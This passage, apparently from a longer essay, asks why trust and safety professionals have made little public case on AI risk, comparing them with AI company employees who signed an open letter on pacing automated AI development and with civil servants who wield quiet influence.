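There are no known open letters or legislative testimony on AI risk from TSPA or the Integrity Institute in 2025 or 2026, and no known survey of their members' views on it. The nearest substitute is a set of workshops that Kelley and colleagues held with 43 specialists, but these cannot show how common any opinion is in the profession. The Integrity Institute survey in which 84% of members wanted more regulation was about social media.

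Without a survey, nobody can say whether most trust and safety professionals share Del Harvey's view that AI safety is the next stage of their field, or resent the attention AI safety gets, as some of the 43 specialists did. An association that wanted to speak for them on AI would first have to survey them. An undated Stanford PACS notice for a workshop with Charlotte Willner described the community as "rarely heard in public discussions" but added that this was beginning to change. So far, mainly individuals in the field have spoken up about AI risk.

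### A letter with more than 1,100 signatures

AI company employees have shown that staff at rival firms can act together. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such pacing could affect their own employers' plans.

Trust and safety professionals have produced nothing comparable, though the field has enough people to do so. Eleven hundred signatures would be about 1% of the workforce that TSPA estimates, or roughly four fifths of the attendance at TrustCon that month.

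The subject of the letter may have made it easier to sign. Asking a government to help slow everybody down does not single out any company, whereas trust and safety staff in 2025 were mostly upset by decisions that particular executives had made. AI researchers are also in great demand, while trust and safety staff have been through years of layoffs. Many trust and safety workers are contractors, who could lose their jobs if a client complained.

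Staff could avoid the first difficulty by changing what they ask for. People from rival companies could jointly ask Congress for a safe harbour for testing whether models produce child abuse images, or for a rule requiring every chatbot company to publish how many users it reports to the police. Neither request would accuse an employer or reveal how a company detects abuse.

Some signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* may work on safeguards. If so, the letter is evidence that safeguards staff will take a public position on AI, but it is weak evidence that they form a third group. They would have signed as AI company employees, about a danger that the AI safety camp already focused on.

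### Influence through daily decisions

Anika Collier Navaroli, a former Twitter policy official, argues in CJR's *Black in Moderation* that trust and safety departments have "quietly acted as the governing bodies for our daily digital interactions". The description fits those departments at AI companies at least as well. Without writing any articles, a policy writer there can decide what a chatbot may tell a very large number of worried teenagers about drugs.

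A group can have a great deal of influence without public advocacy. Civil servants, for example, draft rules and decide cases, usually say nothing in public, and often matter more than the people who write about them. The quiet influence of trust and safety staff is harder to justify. Civil servants answer to ministers, whom a parliament can question and voters can remove, while trust and safety staff answer to executives, and the users they govern have no vote.

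Influence inside a company is also easier to lose than public influence. Meta's leaders undid years of policy work with an announcement in January 2025, and the OpenAI employees who wanted to call the police about conversations they had read lacked the authority to do so. Staff with a public following, or an association willing to defend them, could at least have made such decisions harder for the company.

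Companies also settle some questions, such as whether to offer companion chatbots to children at all, before trust and safety professionals make their daily decisions. Navaroli has left the industry and can argue about that in public. Most of the people who will have to deal with the consequences cannot, or believe they cannot, and neither of their professional bodies has yet made the argument for them.
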